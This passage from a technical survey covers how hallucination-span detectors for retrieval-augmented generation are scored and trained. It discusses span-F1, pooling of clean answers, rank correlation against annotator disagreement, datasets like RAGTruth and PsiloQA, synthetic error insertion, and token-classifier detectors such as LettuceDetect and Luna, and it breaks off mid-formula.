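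The gated score is also biased towards long spans. A detector that located all three faults exactly but called every one an unsupported addition would score 32/54, or 0.59, without distinguishing any types. If it called them all contradictions, it would score 0.07. A typed score should therefore come with the score for assigning the most common category to every span.

### Verdicts on whole answers

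Answer-level F1 ignores positions. Kovács and colleagues treat an answer as flagged if the detector marks at least one span in it. With $TP$ for the faulty answers that the detector flagged, $FP$ for the clean answers it flagged, and $FN$ for the faulty answers it missed,

$$\text{answer-level F1}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The detector flagged the returns answer, which is faulty, so its verdict on the answer is correct. That verdict would still be correct if the detector had marked only "with a receipt", the one claim in the answer that the policy supports.

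On real test sets too, a detector can score much better on whole answers than on spans. In Kovács and colleagues' code test, LettuceDetect-large, an older detector trained on prose, has an answer-level F1 of 0.684 but a span-F1 of only 0.172. Half of the answers in that test are faulty, so flagging every answer would give an answer-level F1 of 0.67. *SOPO* compares two detectors with almost identical answer-level scores, 84.8 and 84.7 out of 100, whose span-F1 scores are 63.3 and 58.7. An answer-level score is the right measure for a system that withholds or regenerates whole answers, but it is poor evidence that a highlighted passage is the faulty one.

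Huang and Lane also score whole sentences, counting a sentence as faulty if any gold span overlaps it. This removes most disagreements about where a span starts and ends, and still roughly locates the fault in answers of several sentences.

### Pooling, averaging and clean answers

A test set has many answers, and there are two common ways to combine them. *Pooling* adds up the characters from all $N$ answers before dividing:

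$$\text{pooled span-F1}=\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{N}|P_i\cap G_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(|P_i|+|G_i|\right)}$$

Su and colleagues evaluate their detectors this way. *Averaging* scores each answer and takes the mean, so every answer has the same weight, whereas pooling gives more weight to answers with many faulty or flagged characters.

Clean answers, which have no gold spans, make the difference much larger. If the detector flags nothing in a clean answer, span-F1 and IoU are both 0/0, and the usual convention is to score the answer 1. If it flags anything, the answer scores 0. Pooling needs no convention, because a clean answer without flags adds nothing to either sum.

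Suppose the shop's test set contains the returns answer and nine clean ones, and the detector flags nothing in the clean ones. Its pooled span-F1 is still 0.44, but its average over the ten answers is (0.44 + 9)/10, or 0.94. A detector that never flags anything would score 0 when pooled and 0.90 when averaged. A false alarm on one comma in one clean answer lowers the average by 0.10 but the pooled score by less than 0.01.

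More generally, let $c$ be the share of clean answers in the test set, $u$ the share of those that the detector leaves unflagged, and $m$ its mean score on the faulty answers. Then

$$\text{average}=c\,u+(1-c)\,m$$

An average is therefore hard to interpret without $c$, which is also the score for flagging nothing. SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition in marking hallucinations in answers about images, averages scores over answers. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* that between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers were clean, depending on the language. Kulakov and colleagues list baseline scores from 0.155 to 0.255, identical on all three of the competition's measures, as one would expect if the baseline marks nothing. Their own detector's average IoU of 0.44 is better compared with those scores than with zero.

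The competing systems returned no spans for 30.7–46.0% of the answers, though far fewer answers were clean. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether a system was right to return no spans, and suggest a separate score for this. Reporting $u$ next to a pooled span-F1 would provide most of that information, and an operator can read $1-u$ as the rate of false alarms on clean answers.

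The convention also matters when researchers use the score to train a detector. Su and colleagues rewarded a model with its span-F1 on each answer, and with 1 when it correctly flagged nothing. Flagging nothing was an easier way to earn the reward than finding exact spans, so the model came to flag too little.

### Scoring against annotators' disagreement

All of these measures assume a single correct set of spans. Mu-SHROOM, a competition at SemEval 2025 (a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing), had several people annotate each answer and kept their differing marks. Each system had to estimate the probability that each character belonged to a hallucination. The organisers used two measures, both averaged over answers. The first was IoU, with a character counted as gold if a majority of annotators had marked it. The second was the *Spearman correlation* between the system's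 probabilities and the share of annotators who had marked each character. It replaces both lists with ranks, gives tied characters their average rank, and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks, from −1 to 1.

In a shorter answer, "You can return items within 60 days with a receipt," two annotators mark "60" and a third marks "60 days". The gold value is 1 for the characters of "60", 1/3 for the five characters of " days", and 0 elsewhere. The table gives scores for three predictions, including IoU under the SHROOM-Visions rule, which treats a character as gold if at least one annotator marked it and as flagged if its predicted probability is above zero.

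| Prediction | IoU, majority | IoU, any annotator | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" only | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| "60 days", same probability throughout | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "60" at 0.9 and " days" at 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The majority column counts the system's own probabilities as flags only above 0.5.)

Changing the rule for merging annotators' labels reverses the order of the two plain predictions, so IoU scores from Mu-SHROOM and SHROOM-Visions measure different quantities. Only the graded prediction does well in every column. The correlation also gives credit for passages on which annotators disagreed, whereas a yes-or-no measure has to count each one as either supported or unsupported.

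However, the flat "60 days" prediction has a rank correlation of 0.998, almost the same as the graded one, because most characters are tied at zero and the measure mainly reflects whether the system separates them from the rest. The correlation also depends only on the order of the probabilities, so 0.09 and 0.03 would score exactly as well as 0.9 and 0.3. Vázquez and colleagues and Kulakov and colleagues both describe it as a test of calibration, but calibration normally means that passages given a probability of 0.9 are at fault about 90% of the time. A rank correlation doesn't measure that, so an operator who wants to set a threshold on the probabilities needs a separate test.

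The correlation is undefined if either list is constant, as happens with every clean answer. In that case, Vázquez and colleagues give credit if the system and the annotators agree on whether the answer contains any hallucination. The measure also requires several annotators per answer and a detector that produces probabilities. Many generative detectors and LLM judges return only a list of passages, which is one reason Huang and Lane chose F1.

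SHROOM-Visions extends the correlation to types by computing it separately for each category that appears in an answer's gold or predicted spans, then averaging the results. Within an answer, a two-character contradiction therefore counts as much as a long unsupported addition, which avoids one weakness of the gated span-F1. As a baseline for this kind of score, Kulakov and colleagues assigned the most frequent type to every span and got 0.248. A trained classifier raised this to 0.336. The untyped correlation rose only from 0.463 to 0.467, so almost all of the gain came from better classification.

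### Comparing published scores

The same detector can get very different scores on what looks like the same test. For LettuceDetect-large on RAGTruth's question-answering task, *SOPO* lists a span-F1 of 64.4 out of 100, while Huang and Lane report 0.833. Huang and Lane average over answers and count tokens instead of characters. They also appear to give a score of 1 when a detector flags nothing in an answer with no gold spans. Flagging anything in such an answer scores 0, yet they report that one model averaged 0.13 on these answers. Most answers in this task have no gold spans, which would explain much of the gap. On RAGTruth's descriptions of businesses, where far more answers have gold spans, the two figures are close (60.0 and 0.614).

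Before comparing two scores, a reader should check that four things match:

- The *test split*. Kovács and colleagues use 2,700 RAGTruth answers and Huang and Lane 2,675, which is a minor difference. How the organisers chose the examples can matter much more. On the typed measure for Chinese in SHROOM-Visions, the ranking of teams on randomly sampled model outputs had a correlation of only 0.575 with their ranking on errors written by people.
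- The *labels*. When annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, as Yu and colleagues report. Under the old labels, a detector that found the other faults would have lost precision for being right. Yu and colleagues' own method has an answer-level F1 of 0.776 on that relabelled subset and 0.845 on a larger relabelled set, while the best competing method goes from 0.424 to 0.724.
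- The *pooling*. This includes the way a paper combines tasks. Su and colleagues give GPT-5 an average of 42.2, the plain mean of its three task scores. *SOPO* lists the same three scores with an overall figure of 42.9. For another detector the two summaries differ by 1.6 points, which is enough to change a close ranking.
- The *treatment of clean answers*. The share of clean answers has to match as well as the rule for scoring them, because an average rises with that share even if the detector stays the same.

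Scores being compared should also use the same unit (characters, tokens or words) and the same rule for merging annotators' labels. Kovács and colleagues warn readers not to treat their table of RAG results, which mixes published figures with their own evaluations, as a single leaderboard. The safest comparison is to run both detectors on the same answers and score them with the same program.

Even then, small differences may be noise. Vázquez and colleagues randomly resampled their test set 25,000 times and re-ranked the systems each time. On the typed measure, the top English system had an average rank of 2.9, and its 95% interval ran from first place to tenth.

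## Obtaining labelled examples

All of these scores depend on gold spans, and fine-tuning a detector takes many thousands more. Researchers can pay people to mark the faults in real model answers. They can also insert faults into correct answers, so they already know each fault's position and type.

### People marking real answers

The main hand-labelled dataset for RAG is RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues. It has 2,965 inputs: 989 questions about daily life, each with three retrieved passages; 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses to describe; and 943 news articles to summarise. Six models responded to every input, producing 17,790 answers. The prompts were ordinary instructions that did not try to provoke errors.

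Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the unsupported passages for $25 an hour. Each page showed them the context and all six answers. Two people labelled every answer independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The dataset has 14,289 marked spans, which appear in 43.1% of the answers.

The marked spans in RAGTruth are distributed very unevenly across tasks and models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers but account for only 7% of the spans. On the daily-life questions, 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers contain a marked span, compared with 510 of the smallest Llama 2 model's. About 60% of the spans come from Llama 2 and Mistral models describing restaurants and bars, so a detector trained on RAGTruth learns largely from those descriptions.

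The annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Two people who each flagged 43% of answers at random would agree on about 51%, so agreement on answers was far above chance. The span figure is harder to interpret because Niu and colleagues do not explain how closely two spans had to match to count as agreement. They also give no figure for agreement on the four types, which would be useful to anyone training a detector to predict the type.

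One of their examples shows why span boundaries are hard to draw. Someone asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. A retrieved passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 for good 3D pictures, and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The answer suggests an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The gold span is that entire 58-character phrase, labelled as evident conflict.

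The passage supports each half of the phrase, but not the combination. Changing "20 and 32" to "24 and 30" would correct the answer, and so would changing "best" to "good". An annotator looking for the smallest span to replace could therefore mark either "20 and 32" or "best", which don't overlap. Against the gold span, a detector that marked "20 and 32" would get a span-F1 of 0.27 and one that marked "best" would get 0.13, though both found the error. A lenient annotator might mark nothing, since the passage recommends weeks 20 to 32.

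*LettuceDetect* (2025), which introduced the first detectors of that name, reproduces a RAGTruth example with a much shorter span. The source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%", the answer has "highest 75%", and the gold span covers only those two words. Here too, changing either word would correct the error, and the span is short only because the two words are adjacent.

The six models all date from 2023, but RAGTruth was still the main test set in 2026. In June of that year, Furumai and colleagues knew of no other public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to score individual tokens. Their second dataset, HalluRAG, had labels only for sentences, so they had to treat every token in a faulty sentence as faulty. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* used RAGTruth for both training and testing in August. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination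 Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used it in September but scored only whole answers.

Some researchers have added answers from newer models. *LUMINA* (2025) used an extended test set with answers from Llama 3 8B, and *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring models through their internal attention patterns, added answers from three Mistral and Qwen models. These models are all small and well behind the strongest ones of 2026. Different models make different mistakes, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did with null values, so a detector's score on 2023 answers may not reliably predict how well it handles current ones.

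### Faults the annotators missed

High agreement between two annotators doesn't mean that the labels are complete, because both may overlook the same fault. In 2025, Blue Guardrails published RAGTruth++, a recheck of 408 answers that raised the number of labelled spans from 86 to 865. It covers question answering and summaries. Yu and colleagues report that two annotators reviewed the answers independently.

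That tenfold rise probably overstates the problem in the rest of the dataset. The original annotators marked an average of 0.21 spans in each of the 408 answers, compared with 0.43 across all question answering and summaries in RAGTruth. But even if the other answers needed far fewer additions, many unsupported passages would still be unlabelled in the original dataset.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 answers from the test set, covering all three tasks, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model audited the answers first. If its judgement matched the original labels, the researchers kept them, having checked 70 such answers and found more than 98% correctly labelled. If its judgement differed, two of the researchers reviewed the answer independently and settled any disagreement by discussion.

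It is unclear how often the human reviewers overruled the model. The method description gives 1,546 as the number of answers the model flagged for review, about 58% of the set. A later case study gives 1,546 as the number of answers whose new labels disagree with the old ones. If both are right, the reviewers never kept the original label of a flagged answer. That would be surprising over so many cases, and would suggest that they relied heavily on the model. Perhaps one of the descriptions is imprecise.

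The new labels are far more extensive in any case. They add 3,540 spans, and 676 answers that had no marked span now have at least one. Yu and colleagues sorted the additions into patterns:

| Pattern | New spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 (38.6%) | The article calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria; the answer calls it a "common route" |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 (25.4%) | An illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew; the answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
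| Inference stated as fact | 621 (17.5%) | The article discusses whether a fraternity could sue for defamation; the answer states that it cannot show financial harm |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 (8.1%) | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10.3%) | |

The second round was surely right to mark the passengers and the plaintiff's name, which are plain mistakes. Their two patterns cover 1,186 of the new spans. Yu and colleagues report a total 3.1 times the original number, which implies roughly 1,700 original spans. If the other spans in those two patterns are as clear as the examples, the first annotators missed about 40% of the faults that almost anyone would accept.

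The generalisations and the inferences stated as fact are more doubtful, and together they make up over half of the additions. "Common route" is a fault if an inference must follow from the context, but many careful readers would accept it. The new span in that sentence is also 88 characters long and includes the purchase of a visa, although Yu and colleagues describe only the claim about the route as a fault.

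There is good reason to be wary of labels from a language model. For *LEMON*, researchers had Qwen2.5-32B label the answers of the three added models, using RAGTruth's own instructions for finding hallucinations. They then checked 220 of the spans it marked, in 90 answers. It rarely missed a hallucination, and most of its errors were false alarms, concentrated in question answering and the business descriptions. It flagged "Cheese (optional)" in a recipe answer, though the recipe includes cheese. It also flagged a pizzeria's location in Santa Barbara because the address field was empty, though another field gave the city. For about 1.7% of the spans in the full test set, the model seems to have listed the span and then explained that it was supported after all, but the software saved the span anyway.

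Human reviewers should catch errors as obvious as the cheese, but they are probably less reliable on borderline spans, especially if they could see the model's objection before forming their own view. RAGTruth++ offers a partial check. It too has many more spans, and Yu and colleagues describe it as the work of independent annotators and don't mention a language model. However, its rate of 2.1 spans per answer is similar to that of the labeller in *LEMON* that marked too many spans, which averaged 2.5 on other models' answers to questions and 1.2 on their summaries.

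The true number of faults probably lies between the old count and the new one. A blind test could narrow the range. New annotators would judge a mixture of old spans, new spans and unmarked passages without knowing which was which.

The choice of labels matters a great deal for LettuceDetect, which learned from RAGTruth's original ones. Yu and colleagues scored a LettuceDetect model on both relabelled sets:

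| Labels | Span precision | Span recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | 91.2% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 72.7% | 29.4% | 41.9% |

On RAGTruth++, nearly everything the detector flags is a fault, but it misses about six in every seven faulty characters. The high precision is weak evidence that the new labels are right, because adding gold spans can never lower a detector's precision. The low recall could mean either that the detector overlooks most faults or that the labels include many things that aren't faults. Many of the added spans look like plain errors in the answers, so the first explanation probably accounts for much of the low recall. The detector would then have learned from its training data to skip the kinds of fault that the original annotators left unmarked.

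Systematic errors in training labels do more harm than random ones. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 answers with up to six human annotations each, and published four additional sets of deliberately noisy labels for it. They found that noise that depended on the example hurt detection significantly, unlike random noise. This may be because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas a detector has few correct labels to learn from if annotators nearly always overlook a certain kind of generalisation.

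### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

RAGTruth combines its annotators' marks into one set of spans, whereas Mu-SHROOM keeps each annotator's marks separate. ODESIA's *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025), a catalogue entry for the dataset, lists yes-or-no and graded span labels, annotator identifiers, and the raw annotations. Chen and colleagues report five annotators for these competition datasets.

Mu-SHROOM is also multilingual, with labelled data in 14 languages, though four of them (Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi) appear only in the test set. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains answers from 38 models, with 1,902 labelled answers for testing and 499 for development. The 3,351 training answers are unlabelled. Having several annotators label each answer is evidently expensive, and it yields enough data to test a detector but hardly enough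 to train one.

It is also less useful here because the spans have no types and the references are Wikipedia pages instead of documents that a system retrieved for the model. It is a good source on how people disagree about span boundaries, but a weaker one on how models misuse a context.

### Inserting errors into correct answers

Kovács and colleagues published a pipeline in July 2026 that avoids most of the searching. It applies to source code, developer tool output, and structured documents. The steps are easiest to follow with the shop's returns policy and this correct answer: "You can return items within 30 days with a receipt, as Section 4 states."

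1. The pipeline starts with a context, a request and an answer that is already correct. For code, the answers are real repairs from SWE-bench, a collection of software issues from GitHub with the changes that fixed them. The pipeline presents each repair as a complete function, a changed fragment or a written instruction to replace one piece of code with another. It also condenses the original issue, with its logs and long discussions, into a short developer request.

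2. A language model proposes a small error. It returns the original text, the replacement and the category, such as "30", "60" and contradiction. The prompt tells it to leave everything around the error unchanged.

3. A program rejects unsuitable proposals. If "30" occurred twice in the answer, the program could not tell which one to replace. It also discards edits that change nothing, cover too much of the answer or contain a giveaway word such as "incorrect". It applies the absence test for fabricated references at this stage too. Only about half of the proposals for code pass.

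4. The program makes the replacement and records where the new text begins and ends. For "60", that is 28–30. Nobody has to compare two versions of the answer or decide where the fault starts.

5. The researchers divide the examples by source. The code in the test set comes from 12 repositories, none of which appears in training, so a detector can't do well by remembering a particular project.

For code, the pipeline also adds definitions that the answer relies on to the context, so that a correct call does not look invented.

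The result is 74,285 new examples, half of them faulty. Of the total, 18,524 come from code, 11,365 from tool output, 5,355 from research papers, 13,803 from the README files that introduce software projects, and 25,238 from Wikipedia.

Kovács and colleagues then reviewed the 2,038 code examples meant for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, first looked for problems with the spans, boundaries and categories. The examples it flagged were judged again, blind, and the researchers settled contested cases by checking the repository as it stood before the fix. Of 44 disputed hallucinations, they upheld 41 and dropped three because the supposed error matched the original code. They removed 23 examples altogether, which left 2,015.

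They also corrected just two categories but tightened 235 boundaries, or roughly one span in eight, since the faulty test examples have just under two spans each. The recorded position of an edit can therefore differ slightly from the position of the fault. If the model had proposed replacing "within 30 days" with "within 60 days", the program would have recorded all 14 characters of the new text, though only the two in "60" are wrong. Additions are even more likely to cause this, because the pipeline can add text only by replacing existing text. To add free shipping, it might replace "states" with "states, and shipping is free", and the span would begin with a word that was fine.

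Nobody has done the same review for the training examples or the other four sources, so similar looseness presumably remains there. The clean answers are also less certain outside code. Developers wrote the code repairs to fix real issues, but a language model wrote many of the "correct" answers for tool output and documents. If one of those answers contains a mistake, a detector trained on it learns to treat the mistake as supported.

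### How reliable are generated labels?

Researchers had inserted errors for training before. Mishra and colleagues did so for their detector FAVA, asking language models to add errors of each of their six types to existing text. (FAVA's test set is a separate matter. Rykov and colleagues list it as synthetic in their overview of datasets, but elsewhere describe it as human-annotated, and Chen and colleagues likewise list it as natural answers with human labels.)

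Xu and colleagues produced the training data for *HAD* in a similar way, but with more fault types and less mechanical checking. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one of their 11 types and three examples, and asked it to introduce that fault. GPT-4o then checked the results against a list of criteria and accepted 82.3% of them, leaving about 90,000 faulty outputs.

Human assessors rejected more of the examples. Xu and colleagues drew 1,240 items from this data for a test set, and two of the researchers assessed whether each item's fault matched its type and met the other criteria. Only 66.4% passed, and the two assessors agreed 80.6% of the time. The researchers repaired many of the failures by hand, but only for the test set. If the training data are of similar quality, about a third of the examples of faults have problems, such as a type that doesn't fit or a span in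 the wrong place.

Kovács and colleagues kept 99% of their code examples, but the comparison overstates their advantage. People re-examined only the examples a model had flagged, and examples with loose boundaries were corrected and kept. Their task was also easier, with three categories instead of 11. Still, checking that a string occurs exactly once, or that a name is absent, leaves less room for error than asking a model whether its own output meets a definition.

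Inserting errors automatically can provide examples in languages for which nobody has marked any answers. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to questions about Wikipedia articles to include errors, using 5,000 answers in each of 215 languages. Each rewrite had an "intensity" between 0 and 1, where values up to 0.2 meant errors that are very hard to detect and values above 0.8 meant complete contradiction of the original. Thoresen and Smart drew the values from a distribution with a mean of 0.2, so most of the errors should be subtle.

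That choice determines how hard the dataset is, but it was not based on observations of real errors. The model also reported the positions of its own changes, whereas Kovács and colleagues used a program to compute them. Detectors trained on this data flagged at least one passage in 60% of one small model's Icelandic answers, compared with 7% of its English answers. Thoresen and Smart caution that false alarms may inflate such rates, particularly in languages with less training data. Measuring any inflation in the Icelandic rate would require a larger set of human labels in that language.

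Rykov and colleagues' PsiloQA dataset contains errors that models actually made, but its labels are automatic. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Then 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages, so their answers were often wrong. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marked the discrepancies. After filtering, the dataset has 63,792 answers for training and 2,897 for testing. Most of the marked spans are shorter than five words.

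Labelling with GPT-4o cost $535, or less than a cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues roughly estimate that human labelling of RAGTruth's question-answering part cost about $3,000, or 50 cents per answer. To check GPT-4o's labels, they had three people mark unsupported spans in 100 English test answers. The average IoU was 76.8% between the people's spans, and 71.0% between GPT-4o's spans and the three people's combined. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but this was tested only in English and with GPT-4o given both the right passage and a reference answer.

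PsiloQA contains the errors a model naturally makes when it has to rely on memory. In RAG, the model is given documents and misreads, stretches or combines them. The ultrasound mistake is unlikely to occur in PsiloQA, because a model has to see both ranges of weeks before it can mix them up.

### Control and realism

The datasets make different compromises:

| Dataset | Where the errors come from | What sets the spans | Types | Size |
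|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Models using supplied documents | Two people per answer | 4 | 17,790 answers |
| Mu-SHROOM | Models' own answers | Several people per answer | None | 2,401 labelled answers |
| PsiloQA | Models answering from memory | GPT-4o | None | About 70,000 answers |
| Kovács and colleagues | Insertion | Position of the edit | 3, with 13 subcategories | 74,285 new examples |
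| Xu and colleagues | Insertion | GPT-4o | 11 | 90,172 training examples |
| Thoresen and Smart | Insertion | GPT-5-mini | None | 5,000 faulty answers in each of 215 languages |

Inserting errors has clear advantages for typed detection. A researcher who needs two thousand fabricated references can generate them, whereas RAGTruth's question-answering data contains so few subtle conflicts that a detector has almost nothing to learn from. The boundaries of inserted errors are also mostly tight and follow a single rule, while no two annotators mark boundaries that consistently.

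Inserted errors may be too easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on HaluEval, a dataset whose faulty answers came from a model told to hallucinate, and it reached an F1 of 99.6%. The same method reached only 66–69% on the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. When they plotted the numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's faulty answers were separate from the correct ones, while answers with natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. A detector can apparently do very well on HaluEval by recognising a style of writing, without checking much against the source.

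Part of that gap must have other causes. RAGTruth's labels miss many faults, so even a perfect detector would score well below 99.6% on them. HaluEval's faulty answers are fabricated throughout, while Kovács and colleagues change only a few characters in each answer and discard altered answers that contain giveaway words, so their errors should be harder to spot by style alone. How much harder is an open question. The fair test would be to train a detector only on inserted errors and evaluate it on natural errors with good labels.

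Inserted errors also tend to differ from natural ones in their position and mix of types. In RAGTruth's questions and summaries, faults cluster towards the end of the answer, and longer answers have more of them, whereas an inserted error goes wherever the model proposes it. Researchers also decide the mix of types. In the code data of Kovács and colleagues, contradictions make up half of the faulty examples, and fabricated references and unsupported additions make up a quarter each. The nearly equal counts of the last two (2,275 and 2,274) suggest a quota. In RAGTruth, unsupported content is far more common than conflict, so a detector trained on the artificial mix may favour "contradiction" in uncertain cases.

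The share of faulty answers matters most to an operator because it affects how many of a detector's flags are right. Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty answers and 10% of clean ones. On a test set that is half faulty, 89% of its flags are right. If only 5% of answers are faulty, which is about GPT-4's rate on RAGTruth's questions, 30% of the same detector's flags are right. Kovács and colleagues chose an even split, and about four in five answers in PsiloQA are faulty, so an operator can't use either dataset to estimate what to expect from real traffic.

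Inserted errors are therefore better suited to training than to a final test. They supply the volume and the error types, but the training data should also include some natural examples. Kovács and colleagues added RAGTruth and PsiloQA to theirs. The test set should consist of answers from the system that the detector will check, in their natural proportions. At least two people should mark each answer, and some cases should be judged blind. At 50 cents an answer, marking 500 would cost $250, although the faults missing from RAGTruth suggest that paying for more time would be wise.

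## Detectors that classify each token

A detector can be trained directly on labelled spans, because each token of an answer is either inside or outside a marked span. LettuceDetect was trained this way on RAGTruth. It is built on ModernBERT, an encoder pretrained on two trillion tokens of text and code, and comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters.

In *LettuceDetect*, a program joins the context, question and answer into one sequence, with separator tokens between them. The encoder processes all three together, so its representation of "60" in the returns answer can reflect the "30" in the policy. The classifier then outputs a probability that each answer token is unsupported.

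Training compares these probabilities with the annotators' labels, which are 1 inside a marked span and 0 elsewhere. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with probability $p_t$ and label $y_t$ for token $t$, the standard loss for such a classifier is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\bigr]$$

The loss is high when the model gives a faulty token a low probability of being unsupported, or gives a supported token a high one. The sum includes only the answer's tokens. The context and question affect the probabilities but have no labels, since the detector doesn't judge whether the returns policy itself is right. Training doesn't use RAGTruth's four types either, so these models return spans without types.

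### From probabilities to character positions

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, records where each token starts and ends. Suppose a detector gives the following probabilities to some tokens of the returns answer, and less than 0.1 to all the others. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Token | Characters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| within | 21–27 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 28–30 | 0.94 |
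| days | 31–35 | 0.41 |
| Section | 55–62 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 63–64 | 0.91 |
| states | 65–71 | 0.22 |
| and | 73–76 | 0.35 |
| shipping | 77–85 | 0.83 |
| is | 86–88 | 0.64 |
| free | 89–93 | 0.88 |

LettuceDetect flags every token above 0.5 and merges neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. The span runs from the start of its first token to the end of its last, including the spaces between them. Here that gives exactly the three gold spans, but other thresholds would not:

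| Threshold | Spans | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | "60 days" (28–35); "Section 9" (55–64); "and shipping is free" (73–93) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | "60" (28–30); "Section 9" (55–64); "shipping is free" (77–93) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | "60" (28–30); "9" (63–64); "shipping" (77–85); "free" (89–93) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the score for the word "is" falls below the threshold, which splits one fault into two fragments. This can happen because the program classifies each token separately, even though the encoder has processed the whole answer. An operator can choose a threshold other than 0.5 using labelled answers from their own system, without retraining the detector.

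### Accuracy, speed and input length

On RAGTruth's test set, the larger LettuceDetect model has a span-F1 of 58.9 out of 100.

| Task | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| Business descriptions | 64.7 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| All | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |

The smaller model scores 55.4. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the best earlier detector in the comparison, scores 52.7. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an LLM judge, scores only 28.3. It found 60.9% of the marked characters, more than LettuceDetect did, but just 18.4% of the characters it flagged were marked. Since RAGTruth's annotators missed many faults, some of the unmarked characters it flagged were probably faults too.

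LettuceDetect performs worst on summaries, where it misses almost two-thirds of the marked characters, so operators should not assume that an unflagged summary is sound. The detector's recall is even lower on re-annotated data.

The main advantage of classifying each token is speed. *LettuceDetect* reports 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured an average of 53 milliseconds per answer for the smaller model and 81 for the larger one on an A100 GPU, or about 19 and 12 answers per second. This is slower, but still fast enough to check an answer before a user sees it.

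Input length is a more serious constraint, because these models accept only 4,096 tokens for the context, question and answer combined. RAGTruth's examples average 801 tokens and none exceeds 2,632, so the benchmark never tests the limit. A system that retrieves several long pages could easily exceed it. If the software then cuts off part of the context, the detector may flag claims that the missing part supports.

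Luna, an earlier encoder with 440 million parameters, handles long contexts by dividing them into windows. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, put the question, the full answer and one slice of the context into each window, and found that windows of 512 tokens worked best. If $p_j^i$ is the probability that window $i$ supports answer token $j$, then

$$p_j=\max_i p_j^i,\qquad P(\text{hallucination})=1-\min_j p_j$$

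A token needs support from only one window, but the whole answer is only as well supported as its least supported token. In the paper's example, one window supports the statement that Washington is the US capital, and another supports the statement that it was founded in 1791. No single window supports the whole sentence, so a detector that checked the full answer against each window separately would wrongly flag it as unsupported.

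Taking the maximum has drawbacks, however. If the current returns policy says 30 days and an outdated copy in another window says 60, Luna will probably accept an answer of 60 days. When a claim combines facts from two windows, such as the sum of two prices, neither window may support it on its own.

Luna can process 16,000 tokens in under a second, but its accuracy was 32% lower on legal contracts of more than 16,000 tokens than on those under 5,000. On RAGTruth, it has an answer-level F1 of 65.4, compared with 79.2 for the larger LettuceDetect model. Luna was not trained on RAGTruth, so the gap is partly due to training data and partly to design.

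The 2026 token classifier from Kovács and colleagues, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, doubles LettuceDetect's limit to 8,192 tokens and starts from a multilingual encoder. Its span-F1 is 0.642 on a combined test set of 10,698 answers, with large differences between sources:

| Source | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| README files | 0.751 |
| PsiloQA | 0.714 |
| Wikipedia | 0.708 |
| Tool output | 0.588 |
| Research papers | 0.579 |
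| RAGTruth | 0.528 |
| Code | 0.508 |

The combined score is higher than LettuceDetect's 58.9, but the two come from different test sets. On RAGTruth, the new model scores lower than both older ones, perhaps because it has to cover many more languages and kinds of text. Its advantage is in code, where the larger of the older models scores only 0.17. Only 11% of the characters that the older model flags there are faulty, compared with 62% for the new one. The new model is the smaller of the two, so the gain probably comes mostly from training on code. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a generative detector trained on the same examples, does better than the new model on every source.

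### Recovering a hidden token

A token classifier flags tokens without showing why. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase describe a detector that also points to a place in the context. It hides part of the answer and checks whether the context contains something that fits the gap. Supported words should be easier to recover this way than unsupported ones.

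The detector uses ModernBERT too. During training, two mask tokens replace a phrase $s$ of the answer, and the encoder reads the context together with the masked answer. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be its representations of the two masks, and $d_i$ its representation of context token $i$. The confidence for the phrase is

$$c(s)=\max_{i\le j}\bigl[\operatorname{sim}(m_1,d_i)+\operatorname{sim}(m_2,d_j)\bigr]$$

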